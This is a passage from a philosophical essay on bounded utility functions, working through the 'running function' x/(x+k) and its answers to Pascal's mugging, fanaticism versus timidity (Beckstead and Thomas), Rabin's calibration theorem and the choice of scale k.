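With dominance as a tie-breaker, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity then requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any mixture with a positive chance of C has negative expected utility, so it is worse than B, whose expected utility is zero. A mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. Since no mixture is exactly as good as B, the ranking violates continuity.

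One could give up continuity, but Kosonen also shows that continuity implies bounded utility for agents who maximise expected utility, so giving it up means losing one of the main arguments for a bound.

Another response is to assign such states an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, describe Rene, who can have a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, one of which wins $10. She strictly prefers taking the ticket to leaving it but wouldn't pay any amount for it, however small. They consider these preferences rational and represent them with an infinitesimal probability of winning. Kosonen objects that if infinitesimals only break ties, continuity fails as before, and if they do more than that, the theory is no longer standard expected utility theory.

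The simplest course is to apply dominance only to states whose probability is an ordinary positive number. Kosonen notes that people usually define it this way, and expected utility theory then satisfies it. The restriction leaves out some improvements that seem worth having. In a case Kosonen takes from Jeffrey Russell, an ideally sharp dart spares a child from malaria if it hits one particular point. An agent with the running function is indifferent to that prospect, though wanting it seems better.

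### Infinite amounts

The running function can also be extended to an infinite amount of the good. The natural value is the function's limit, 1, which is higher than the utility of any finite amount. Because this value is finite, the agent can still prefer a sure finite amount to a gamble on an infinite one. With k at 1,000 lives, saving 9,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.9, so the agent prefers it to an 89% chance of saving infinitely many people.

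The bound also helps with a problem that Chen and Rubio raise for infinite utilities. Suppose two gambles each pay an infinite reward on heads, but on tails the first pays nothing and the second pays 10,000 units. If the infinite reward has infinite utility, both gambles have infinite average utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer the second. With the running function and k at 1,000, the average utilities are 0.5 and 0.955, so the agent prefers the second gamble.

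But if the agent already has an infinite amount, adding one more unit doesn't raise its utility. In the usual arithmetic, infinity plus one is still infinity, so both amounts have a utility of 1, and they would still have equal utility if infinity were given a different one. An agent with a bounded utility function can therefore always prefer more only when the amounts are finite.

Chen and Rubio propose using John Conway's surreal numbers, a system in which the infinite number ω is smaller than ω + 1 and the ordinary rules of algebra still hold. The running function's formula works for surreal numbers too. Going from ω to ω + 1 units raises utility by k / ((ω + k)(ω + k + 1)), which is positive but infinitesimal. An agent using this function would take the extra unit for free but wouldn't give up any ordinary amount of utility for it, just as Rene would pay nothing for her ticket. Chen and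 Rubio develop their theory only for finitely many states, and their version of continuity allows mixtures with surreal probabilities.

Infinite amounts may also matter in practice. Kosonen cites Bostrom's remark that, on recent cosmological evidence, the world is probably infinite and so contains infinitely many people. If x counts every happy life anywhere, it may be infinite whatever the agent does. An agent that was certain of this would give every option a utility of 1 and wouldn't care about saving anyone. An agent that is only 99% confident still accepts free improvements, because each one raises utility in the 1% of cases where x is finite. The problem doesn't arise if x counts only the lives that depend on the agent's choice.

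### Rounding error

A computer can round other strictly increasing formulas to exactly 1, as it can the exponential. Standard double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so 1 − 1/x² rounds to exactly 1 from 2²⁷ units on, or about 134 million. The program treats all amounts above that as equal, as if the formula were capped.

Well before then, adding a single unit sometimes leaves the stored utility unchanged. This happens beyond 2¹⁸ (262,144) units, where the next unit adds about as much utility as the gap between neighbouring stored numbers. For the running function with k at 1,000, it begins at around three billion units.

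The remedy is to store the shortfall from the limit, which is k/(x + k) for the running function, and to prefer the option with the smaller expected shortfall. The computer keeps 16 significant digits for small numbers as well as large ones, so the program can easily distinguish the shortfall for 10³⁰ lives, about 10⁻²⁷, from the shortfall for 2 × 10³⁰ lives, which is half that.

Rounding can still hide an improvement when the program adds up the shortfalls across states. If there is also a 10% chance that nobody survives, that state contributes 0.1 to the expected shortfall, and adding 10⁻²⁷ to 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The program should instead subtract one option's shortfall from the other's in each state, multiply the difference by the state's probability, and add the results. States that the improvement doesn't affect then contribute exactly zero.

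For amounts above about 9 × 10¹⁵, double precision can't represent every whole number, so x + 1 may be stored as x. Exact whole numbers and fractions avoid this if they fit in the computer's memory. 3↑↑↑3 is far too large to write out, so one has to rely on the algebra for amounts of that size.

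## Measuring the risks the function will take

An agent with the running function accepts any gain that is free, but most gains come with some risk of loss. Suppose the agent holds x units of a good for certain. It can exchange them for a gamble that gives a larger amount y if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let r be the probability of failure. Since U(0) = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of (1 − r) × U(y), and the agent is indifferent when that equals U(x). It therefore accepts any risk smaller than

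r = 1 − U(x)/U(y).

For a linear agent this comes to (y − x)/y, so it will stake 1,000 lives on saving 4,000 if the chance of failure is below 3/4. For the running function, the same formula gives

r = k/(x + k) × (y − x)/y.

The first factor, 1 − U(x), is the distance left to the limit, and it depends only on what the agent already holds. The second is the risk that a linear agent would accept for the same prize. An agent that holds k units accepts half that risk, and an agent that holds 999k accepts a thousandth of it.

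If the prize is one more unit, the formula becomes k/((x + k)(x + 1)). If it is twice what the agent holds, the formula becomes k/(2(x + k)). As the prize grows, (y − x)/y approaches 1 without reaching it, so the acceptable risk stays below k/(x + k) for every finite amount. With k at 1,000 lives, the largest acceptable chances of saving nobody are:

| Lives held for certain | Agent | To save one more | To save twice as many | To save any finite number |
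|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Running function | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4 | below 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | Linear | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 2 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 million | Running function | 1 in 1.001 billion | 1 in 2,002 | below 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 million | Linear | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 2 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 billion | Running function | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 2,000,002 | below 1 in 1,000,001 |
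| 1 billion | Linear | 1 in 1,000,000,001 | 1 in 2 | anything short of certainty |

A linear agent will stake a billion lives on a coin flip if the prize is slightly more than two billion lives, but the agent with the running function won't stake them for any prize if the risk of losing them is as high as one in a million.

With k at 1,000 lives, such an agent accepts up to a 25% risk of losing 1,000 people in order to save 2,000. It refuses a 1% risk only if k is below about 20 lives.

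### Compensation and insurance

The formula can also be turned round, to ask how large a prize would make up for a given risk. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, study this question for a person who might lose all their wealth, and they call the extra wealth that just makes up for the risk the compensating premium. For an agent that holds 1,000 lives, again with k at 1,000, the total that it must stand to save is:

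| Risk of saving nobody | Running function | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| 40% | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 49% | 50,000 | 1,961 |
| 49.9% | 500,000 | 1,996 |
| 50% | no finite number | 2,000 |

The two agents require moderately different prizes at a risk of 25%. As the risk approaches 50%, the required prize rises sharply for one agent and hardly changes for the other.

Foncel and Treich also ask how much a person would pay to remove a small risk of losing everything. This amount is roughly the probability of the loss multiplied by U(x)/U′(x), where U′(x) is the slope of the utility curve at x. The ratio is the "fear of ruin" in their title, a term from the economists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz. It equals x for a linear agent and x(x + k)/k for the running function, which is (x + k)/k times as large.

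With a million lives secure and k at 1,000, that factor is 1,001. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that all million people die, a linear agent would let one person die for certain to remove the risk, since the risk costs one life on average. The agent with the running function would let 1,000 people die. The same caution protects it from bad gambles, but here it looks excessive.

### Why the agent is not fanatical

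No prize has a utility as high as 1, so a chance p of any prize is worth less than p. The agent therefore keeps a sure x, however large the prize, unless

p > x/(x + k).

An agent isn't fanatical if there is even one sure payoff that it won't give up for some small chance of a finite prize, however large the prize. With k at 1,000, saving two lives for certain has a utility of 0.0020, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving any finite number has an expected utility below 0.0010, so the agent saves the two.

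The proof also covers gambles with many possible prizes. If the total probability of winning any prize is p, the expected utility is still below p, because every prize has a utility below 1.

But the same inequality applies when p is close to 1. Kosonen objects that, on a bounded view, saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number with a probability of almost one. With k at 1,000, saving a billion lives for certain is better than a 99.9999% chance of saving any finite number. Anyone who uses a bounded function to refuse one-in-a-thousand gambles must also refuse gambles like this one, since both refusals follow from the existence of a limit. Changing k changes the amounts at which they occur.

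### What the agent will pay the mugger

The mugger asks for only a small part of what his victim has, so the victim doesn't risk ending with nothing. Suppose Pascal can expect b happy days, the wallet is worth s of them, and he gives the mugger's promise a probability p. If he pays, he has b − s days for certain and a chance p of a prize whose utility is below 1. He compares how far each option falls short of the limit:

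- If he keeps the wallet, the shortfall is k/(b + k).
- If he pays, the expected shortfall is more than (1 − p) × k/(b − s + k), though a large enough prize brings it as close to that figure as one likes.

The second figure is smaller than the first only if

s < p × (b + k).

A linear agent accepts a promise of Y extra days if s is less than p × Y. So the running function has the same effect as capping every promise at b + k days and then reasoning linearly. Whether the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days or 3↑↑↑↑3 days, Pascal will give up no more than a linear agent would for a promise of b + k days.

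Let b be 10,000 days and k be 36,500 days (about 100 years), so b + k is 46,500 days. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. At that probability, he would give up at most 4.65 × 10⁻¹² days, or 0.4 microseconds, of happy life for any promise, however large. To get a wallet worth one day, the mugger would have to raise Pascal's confidence above 1 in 46,500, more than two hundred billion times what it is, and naming a larger number doesn't make him more believable.

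Foncel and Treich discuss a coefficient, due to the economist Michael Jones-Lee, that measures this kind of caution. It applies to bounded utility functions and gambles with a small stake and a very large prize, such as a lottery jackpot. The coefficient is the slope of the curve divided by the distance left to the limit. For the running function it is 1/(b + k). A gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning exceeds the coefficient multiplied by the stake.

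The limit also makes it unnecessary for remote possibilities to cancel. Yudkowsky worried that a machine that calculated such probabilities carefully would have its choices "overwhelmingly dominated" by tiny differences between them. With the running function, if paying makes a vast prize more likely by 10⁻²², the difference can add at most 10⁻²² to expected utility, while the last of Pascal's 10,000 days adds about 0.00002. (All of this concerns promises. A threat of harm raises the separate question of whether utility has a lower limit.)

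### A limit can be too high to help

Kosonen notes that someone whose utility is bounded will still pay the mugger if the upper bound is high enough. A bound is high when it lies far above the value of ordinary stakes, which for the running function means a large k. The function's limit is always 1, but multiplying every utility by k changes no choice, and on that scale the first unit adds about 1 and the limit is k.

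Bostrom's mugger first points out that 10¹⁶ happy days at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ would be a fair exchange for the wallet, then offers 10¹⁸. If k is above roughly 10¹⁶ days, or 28 trillion years, Pascal accepts the second offer and loses his wallet, even though his utility function is bounded and he isn't fanatical. A less credible mugger would fail if k is near 10¹⁶ days, because at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ Pascal wouldn't give up more than about nine seconds of happy life for any promise.

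The same thing can happen when the good is other people's lives. An agent with k at 10²⁷ lives would let one person die for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, because the gamble has an expected utility of 5 × 10⁻²⁷ and saving the one person has a utility of 10⁻²⁷.

A bound guarantees that for every probability, however small, there is some sure amount the agent won't give up for that chance of any prize. But that amount may be enormous, and the agent can behave like a fanatic when the sure amount is smaller. Whether the agent refuses a particular long shot depends on k, and having a bound doesn't determine how large k should be.

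### Where the agent stops trading with the devil

The devil of Beckstead and Thomas avoids the mugger's difficulty, because each of his offers is perfectly credible and nearly safe. With k at 100 years, the running function ranks his tickets as follows, each offering ten times the years of the last at 0.999 times the probability:

| Trades taken | Years | Probability | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
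|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 0.0909 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9091 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | almost 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

The agent stops after five trades, when it has a probability of about 0.995 of living 100,000 years. A linear agent never stops, because every trade multiplies its expected number of years by 9.99.

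The risk formula gives the stopping point without a table. For a tenfold prize, (y − x)/y is 0.9, so the agent accepts a further 0.1% risk only if 0.9 × k/(x + k) is more than 0.001. That holds while x is below 899k, or 89,900 years here. Earlier risks don't change the stopping point, because they reduce the expected utility of accepting and of refusing by the same factor.

No finite number of years would make the sixth trade acceptable. At 100,000 years, the ceiling on acceptable risk is 100/100,100, or about 0.000999, which is just below the trade's risk of 0.001. The devil could instead reduce the risk. If each trade carried a risk of only one in a million, the agent would keep trading up to 100 million years and then refuse every larger number, after accepting a total risk of about eight in a million.

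This agent looks prudent only because the devil began with small trades. Suppose that, when it had one year for certain, he had offered it a 1% chance of a million years and a 99% chance of dying that night. The agent would accept, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.0100 and the sure year has 0.0099. One year is so short compared with k that the agent has almost none of the utility it could ever have. But once it has 100,000 years, it won't take even a 0.1% risk of dying.

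Unlike with a linear agent, there is still a limit to how far the devil can lower this agent's probability of getting anything. Every trade the agent accepts raises its expected utility, which is always below that probability. An agent that starts with a sure year therefore never ends up with a probability below 0.0099, however many trades the devil offers and in whatever order.

### Timid, fanatical or non-transitive

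The devil's trades suggest that an agent with transitive preferences must be either timid or fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank prospects is timid, fanatical or non-transitive, even if it doesn't use expected utility.

The proof needs a precise definition of a slight fall in probability. Beckstead and Thomas use a standard of closeness, which is a rule that determines which positive probabilities are close to each other. They require that q is close to p whenever p is close to q, and that every positive probability has an interval around it whose members are all close to it. Under one standard, a fall of 0.1% might be slight, while another might allow only a billionth of that.

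A theory counts as timid only if, however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, in some cases no increase in the payoff makes up for such a fall. This keeps ordinary caution from counting as timidity, since refusing to halve your chances of winning, however large the prize, isn't enough to make you timid.

If a theory is not timid, then under some standard, a large enough increase in the payoff always more than makes up for a slight fall in its probability. We can therefore start from any sure payoff and build a chain of prospects like the devil's, each better than the one before, until the probability falls to any target above zero. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is fanatical.

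A finite number of slight steps is always enough to reach the target. A chain could stall if its steps kept shrinking, as in the sequence 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, which halves the distance to one half each time but never reaches it. The second condition on closeness ensures that the chain can get past one half. Some interval around one half contains only probabilities that are close to one half, and the sequence eventually enters it. From there, one slight step leads to exactly one half and another leads below it. The same reasoning applies to any other point at which the chain might stall. With steps of 0.1%, it takes 48,331 to get below 10⁻²¹.

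Philosophers have used chains like this in other debates, usually trading the quality of a good for its quantity, as when each life in the chain is slightly less pleasant but much longer than the one before. A critic of those chains can reply that quality drops sharply at some step. Beckstead and Thomas think this reply is harder to make about probability, because its numerical structure is well established and no natural threshold separates high probabilities from low ones.

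The other premise one could reject is transitivity. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, finds rejecting it unattractive, because if every deal is better than the one before, it is hard to see how the last could fail to be better than the first. An agent that maximises expected utility can't reject transitivity, since it ranks prospects by a single number and any such ranking is transitive.

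### Why every bounded function is timid

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when its utility function is bounded. A direct proof also shows the amounts at which the agent becomes timid.

Suppose utility is bounded above, and let M be the lowest number that no utility exceeds. For any standard of closeness, choose a probability q below 1 that counts as close to 1. Utilities get arbitrarily close to M, so some payoff x has U(x) greater than q × M. A probability q of any payoff has an expected utility of at most q × M, so x for certain is better. This holds for every standard of closeness, so the agent is timid.

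For the running function, x is any amount above qk/(1 − q). With q at 0.999 and k at 100 years, this threshold is 99,900 years, which is why the agent turned down the devil's offer at 100,000 years.

Conversely, if utility has no upper bound, then for any payoff x, any probability p and any smaller, nonzero probability q, some payoff y has a utility greater than p/q times U(x). Getting y with probability q is then better than getting x with probability p, so the agent isn't timid.

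The proof doesn't depend on the running function always rising. Agents whose utility has a hard cap are also timid, as are those that use the exponential or arctangent function. A strictly increasing function lets the agent accept every free improvement, but it can't make the agent willing to take a sufficiently small risk for every sufficiently large improvement. Beckstead and Thomas note that for any bounded function that gives some payoff a positive utility, there is a payoff x and a number n such that no finite payoff is worth more than n times as much as x. With the running function, for example, no amount has twice the utility of k.

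How bad this timidity is may depend on what is at stake. Francis allows that it might be reasonable to turn down ten times as many years of one's own life to avoid a slightly higher risk of death, but finds timidity very hard to accept when the tickets save other people. Let k be ten billion lives and let the devil's first ticket save one person. After 13 trades, the agent holds a ticket that would save ten trillion lives. It then refuses to give up another 0.1% of its chance of success for a ticket that would save a hundred trillion, or any larger number.

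One could defend the refusal by saying that even a 0.1% cut in the chance of saving ten trillion people is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the loss is much smaller. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An agent whose k is 10 lives prefers this raffle to a 9.9% chance of saving any finite number, because 0.1 × U(1,000) is 0.09901, which is more than 0.099.

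We can now change the mechanism in steps. After the first change, it saves 10,000 people if it works, but 1% of the time that it is triggered it malfunctions and saves only 999. After the second, it saves 100,000 if it works and 998 if it malfunctions. Each change seems a clear improvement, because it multiplies the number saved by ten when the mechanism works and reduces the number saved by one when it malfunctions, which is 99 times less likely. But after 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves nobody when it malfunctions, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, which the agent ranked below the original raffle. The agent must therefore reject at least one of the changes.

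When k is 10 lives, the agent accepts the first five changes, after which the mechanism saves 100 million lives if it works and 995 if it malfunctions. It rejects the sixth, because saving a billion instead of 100 million would add 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ to its expected utility, while saving 994 instead of 995 would subtract 9.91 × 10⁻⁹. It would still reject the change if the working mechanism saved more than a billion, because the gain over saving 100 million would stay below 9.90 × 10⁻⁹ however many people were saved. When k is 1,000 lives, the agent accepts the sixth change and rejects the seventh.

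## Setting the scale on which the curve flattens

A later comment in the LessWrong thread criticized the utility function 1 − 1/n², where n is the number of people living good lives. Ten good lives for certain have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with nobody alive otherwise, has an expected utility of about 0.9. An agent with this function prefers the ten, so it would kill all but ten of 3↑↑↑3 people to prevent a 10% chance that everyone dies.

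As the commenter suspected, other bounded functions have the same problem to some extent, but this example is so shocking because its function flattens near one life. It reaches half its limit at 1.4 lives and 99% at ten, which leaves 1% of all possible utility for everyone after the tenth person. The running function leads to the same conclusion about ten lives only if k is about 1.1 lives or less.

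If k is ten billion lives instead, ten lives have a utility of about 10⁻⁹, and the 90% chance of a vast number is about 900 million times as good, so the agent takes it. But the problem returns with larger numbers. A trillion lives for certain have a utility of 0.990, so the agent won't give them up for a 90% chance of any finite number.

The larger k also makes the agent accept gambles with a much lower chance of success. When k is 1,000 and the agent can save ten people for certain, it refuses every gamble with less than about a 1% chance of success. When k is ten billion, it will let those ten people die for any chance above one in a billion, if the prize is large enough. For example, it will do so for a two-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people.

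### Why one scale can't satisfy both demands

The agent gives up a sure x for a chance p of some large enough prize only if p is greater than x/(x + k). Rearranged, the condition is

x < k × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 9 for a 90% chance and about a billionth for a one-in-a-billion chance. Doubling k doubles the sure amount the agent will give up at any given odds.

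| k, in lives | Sure lives above which it refuses a 90% chance of any number | Most it gives up for a one-in-a-million chance | Most it gives up for a one-in-a-billion chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ |

The central trade-off in choosing k is that a small k makes the agent too cautious when it already has a moderate amount, while a large k makes it accept long shots when the sure amount is moderate. Someone who thinks the agent should give up a trillion sure lives for a 90% chance of vastly more must set k above 1.1 × 10¹¹. With k that high, the agent will let 111 people die for a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize.

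A curve with a different shape can do better on both counts. Take the square roots of x and k and put them into the running function:

U(x) = √x/(√x + √k).

This function is also strictly increasing and has a limit of 1. If k is ten billion, the agent won't give up ten sure lives for a chance below about one in 32,000, however large the prize, but it will give up any sure number of lives below 810 billion for a 90% chance of a large enough prize. At ordinary stakes, the curve behaves like a plain square root, so the agent would save one person for certain rather than flip a coin between saving three and saving none. Someone who wants the agent to be nearly linear for small numbers of lives can't use this curve.

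### Cases meant to count against every scale

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent is risk-averse enough to avoid fanaticism, its risk aversion will be unacceptable in other cases. In their fair-coin example, the first option gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds a second of misery on tails. They stipulate that the utility of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to its upper limit for the agent to refuse the second option. Since heads and tails are equally likely, we only have to compare the utility gained on heads with the utility lost on tails.

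Suppose k is 100 years and a second of misery is as bad as the first second of happy life is good. The additional years add about 10⁻⁸ to utility, and the second of misery subtracts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore accepts the extra second, as it would for any k above about 18 years. With k at 100 years, it refuses only if the first option already offers more than about 3 × 10¹¹ happy years on heads.

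This shows that the stipulation is false for many reasonable scales, so the example with its original numbers isn't an objection to them. But replacing 10¹⁰ years with 10¹² brings the refusal back. The original numbers also produce it if a second of misery is more than about 32 times as bad as a second of happiness is good, which is plausible for severe pain. A sensible distrust of tiny probabilities can't excuse the refusal, because the only probability involved is one half.

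The shape of the curve matters even more here than in the case of the ten lives. For the running function, the point at which the agent refuses grows with the square of k. For the exponential with k at 100 years, that point is only about 2,200 happy years, and k would have to be about 270 million years to raise it above 10¹⁰ happy years.

Kosonen makes the objection harder to answer by using other people's lives. In this version, tails brings one headache or two instead of the misery. A person might accept that their own ten-billionth year adds little, but it is odd to think that a new person's happy life matters less because many others are happy.

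Suppose a headache is as bad as the loss of a millionth of a happy life, or about 40 minutes. With k at 1,000 lives, the agent begins to refuse the second headache when heads already brings a trillion happy lives. With k at ten billion, it begins to refuse at 10²⁶. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes an estimate by Bostrom that a future interstellar civilisation could support far more, the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. To accept the second headache for more lives when heads already brings 10⁵², the agent needs k to be at least 10²³. It would then let ten billion people die for a chance of slightly more than one in 10¹³ of a large enough prize.

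The raffle that begins with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people leads to a similar result. With k at 1,000 lives, the agent rejected the seventh change to the mechanism. With k at ten billion, it accepts 19 changes and rejects the twentieth, when the mechanism already saves 10²² people if it works. Each further tenfold increase in k leads it to accept about two more. For it to accept all 1,000, k must be around 10⁵⁰⁰ lives, and an agent with that k would pay Pascal's mugger in any version of the story with a less absurd number.

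So Beckstead and Thomas are right that no finite scale removes these refusals. How much they count against a particular scale depends on how many people the mechanism already saves when they occur. Refusing to risk one life in a malfunction when the mechanism already saves a billion people is much worse than refusing when it already saves 10²², if only because a real agent is far more likely to face the first choice. But someone who thinks both refusals are plainly mistaken can't accept any k.

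### When a small scale makes tiny probabilities matter more

Lowering k doesn't always make the agent pay less attention to tiny probabilities. Tarsney shows this with a choice between saving a life and slightly reducing the risk of human extinction, when the future will probably be very good anyway. Near the upper limit of utility, another life adds so little that even a minute reduction in the risk can be worth more.

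Suppose there will be 10¹⁶ lives in total, unless a disaster with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ limits the number to ten billion. An agent can either remove that risk or save one more life for certain. A linear agent saves the life, because removing the risk saves only 0.0001 lives on average. Under the running function with k set to ten billion, removing the risk adds 5 × 10⁻²¹ to expected utility, while saving the life adds only 10⁻²², so the bounded agent removes the risk and lets the person die.

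Lowering k to 1,000 makes this slightly worse. The agent agrees with the linear agent only if k is above about a trillion lives. This is the same fear of ruin that made the agent pay so much for insurance. It is a reason to choose a larger k, whereas the mugger is a reason to choose a smaller one.

### Why small gambles are a bad guide

One could try to measure k from the gambles that people turn down, instead of arguing about vast numbers. Many people would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. According to *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000), an expected utility maximiser who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip, however much they could win. But hardly anyone would refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion.

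Rabin proved the general theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. It assumes only that utility rises with wealth and that the curve is concave. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. If a woman with wealth W refuses the bet, the next $110 would add no more utility than her last $100 did. The average dollar in the upper range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the average dollar in the lower range.
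2. Because the curve is concave, the dollar at W + 110 is worth no more than the average in the upper range, and the dollar at W − 100 is worth at least the average in the lower range. So the first is worth at most 10/11 as much as the second, and they are $210 apart.
3. She refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so this holds for any two dollars that are $210 apart. All the money she could ever gain is then worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times as much as her last dollar.
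4. Going down, each $210 makes a dollar at least 11/10 times as valuable. Losing $1,680 therefore costs her at least 2,400 times the value of her last dollar, which is more than any gain could make up for.

Rabin's more exact calculation reduces the $1,680 to $1,000. The third step also shows that her utility is bounded above. Refusing a small bet often enough commits her to a utility function that flattens within a few thousand dollars.

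The running function can't describe her, because an agent with that function becomes more willing to gamble as its secure wealth grows. An agent with secure wealth b refuses the bet only if b + k is below $2,200, so a person with $50,000 who refuses it doesn't have this utility function, whatever the value of k.

The exponential can describe her if k is below about $1,100. Rabin cites an example from Hansson with a smaller k, in which a person with this kind of curve is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21. This implies that k is about $14.50, and that the person prefers the sure $7 to any lottery with less than a 38% chance of winning (Rabin rounds this to 40%), however large the prize.

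Measuring k in lives would lead to the same mistake. Suppose an official who has secured 1,000 lives turns down a coin flip that would lose 100 of them or save 110 more. If the running function describes the official's preferences, k must be below 1,200 lives. But an agent with k that low would refuse to give up 10,800 secured lives for a 90% chance of saving any number of people, however large. The official probably doesn't have such extreme preferences and turned down the coin flip for some other reason.

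Rabin thinks the usual reason is loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people mind losses from the status quo much more than they value gains of the same size. People also tend to judge each gamble separately. Someone may turn down a single coin flip that loses $100 or gains $200 but would happily take a hundred of them together, since the chance of losing money overall is then only one in 2,300. Neither habit shows how quickly extra wealth loses its value to a person as they get richer.

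The theorem can hold under weaker assumptions. If a person turns down a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must turn down one that loses $4,000 or gains $635,670, even if their utility curve is straight above $350,000. Giving up expected utility is not enough to avoid such results. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to a wide range of other theories.

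Rabin does accept that diminishing returns explain much of people's caution about very large financial risks, so choices with large stakes are better evidence about k. But at the scale of billions of lives, we have no real choices to observe, only people's judgments about imaginary cases.

### What could justify a particular scale

The technical arguments for a bound don't help us choose k. Kosonen shows that the standard axioms require a bound, but the running function satisfies them whether k is one life or 10⁵⁰⁰ lives.

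The wish to avoid fanaticism also barely constrains k. Tarsney quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that someone should give up a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of something better and death otherwise. If that life lasts 80 years, any k below 8 × 10¹⁰¹ years rules out the gamble. Judgments about less extreme probabilities would narrow the range, but people hold them less firmly.

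A better justification would come from facts about the good itself, and there may be such facts about years of one's own life. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that a life would become tedious if it went on long enough. If most of what a person could enjoy ran out after a few centuries, that would be a reason to set k at a few centuries, whether or not anyone worried about muggers. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of this, and they find a limit less plausible for other goods. The billionth person saved doesn't enjoy life less than the first, so boredom can't explain why saving them should add less utility.

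Another approach is to start from a probability that sensible people already ignore. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below one in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and reasonable people don't worry about it. Kosonen reports that the mathematician Condorcet had a similar reason for choosing one in 144,768. They wanted to treat smaller probabilities as zero, which is a different theory, but one could use their figures to set k. If the agent should never let one person die for a chance of one in 10,000 or less, k can be at most 9,999 lives, or 144,767 with Condorcet's figure.

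This at least connects k to something people do, but it depends on choosing one life as the sure amount. If the agent should refuse such chances only when it would have to give up 1,000 lives, k can be a thousand times larger. With k at 9,999 lives, an agent that could save about 90,000 people for certain would refuse a 90% chance of saving any number, however large, which seems far too timid for a government.

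One could also choose k by asking how good the future might realistically be. A defender of bounds on LessWrong placed the limit somewhat above the best future they hoped for, which keeps the curve from flattening at any number of lives the agent might actually bring about. But if the best future contains 10⁵² lives and k is about as large, the agent will let ten billion people die for a chance of slightly more than one in 10⁴² of a large enough prize. Critics of bounds can therefore object to a modest k because it looks like a failure to care about large numbers, and to an astronomical k because the agent then behaves, in every practical case, as if its utility were unbounded.

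To illustrate a hard cap, Tarsney mentions the possibility that every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives has the same, maximal utility. He gives no argument for the number and finds the view implausible. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should favour a position on which rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite. An agent may then have incomplete preferences, meaning that it sometimes neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good.

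We can model such an agent by giving it a range of scales and having it prefer an option only if that option has higher expected utility for every k in the range. Suppose the range runs from 10,000 to a trillion lives, and the agent can save ten people for certain. It prefers to save them if the alternative is a chance of less than one in 100 billion, whatever the prize. It prefers the gamble if the chance is better than one in 1,001 and the prize is large enough. For chances in between, it has no preference if the prize is large enough. It still accepts every free improvement over finite amounts, because these raise expected utility for every k. Someone has to choose the ends of the range, but they no longer have to defend one exact value of k.

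## Deciding which quantity the function applies to

Before an agent can use the running function, it has to decide what x measures. This could be the number of good lives that anyone ever lives, the number of extra lives that the agent's own choice brings about, or those extra lives as a share of the most it could have achieved. A linear agent makes the same choices whether it counts all the lives or only the extra ones, because the lives that exist anyway add the same amount to every option's expected utility. A bounded function that always rises has to be curved, so an agent that uses one may choose differently depending on which lives it counts.

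### Counting every life

Anyone who thinks that a good life is equally good wherever and whenever someone lives it has a reason to count every good life. But the utility of helping one person then depends on how many others have good lives. With k at ten billion, one more good life adds 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to utility if ten billion already exist, but only 10⁻¹⁸ if 10¹⁴ do. The extra life adds about 25 million times as much utility in the first case, though it is just as good for the person living it.

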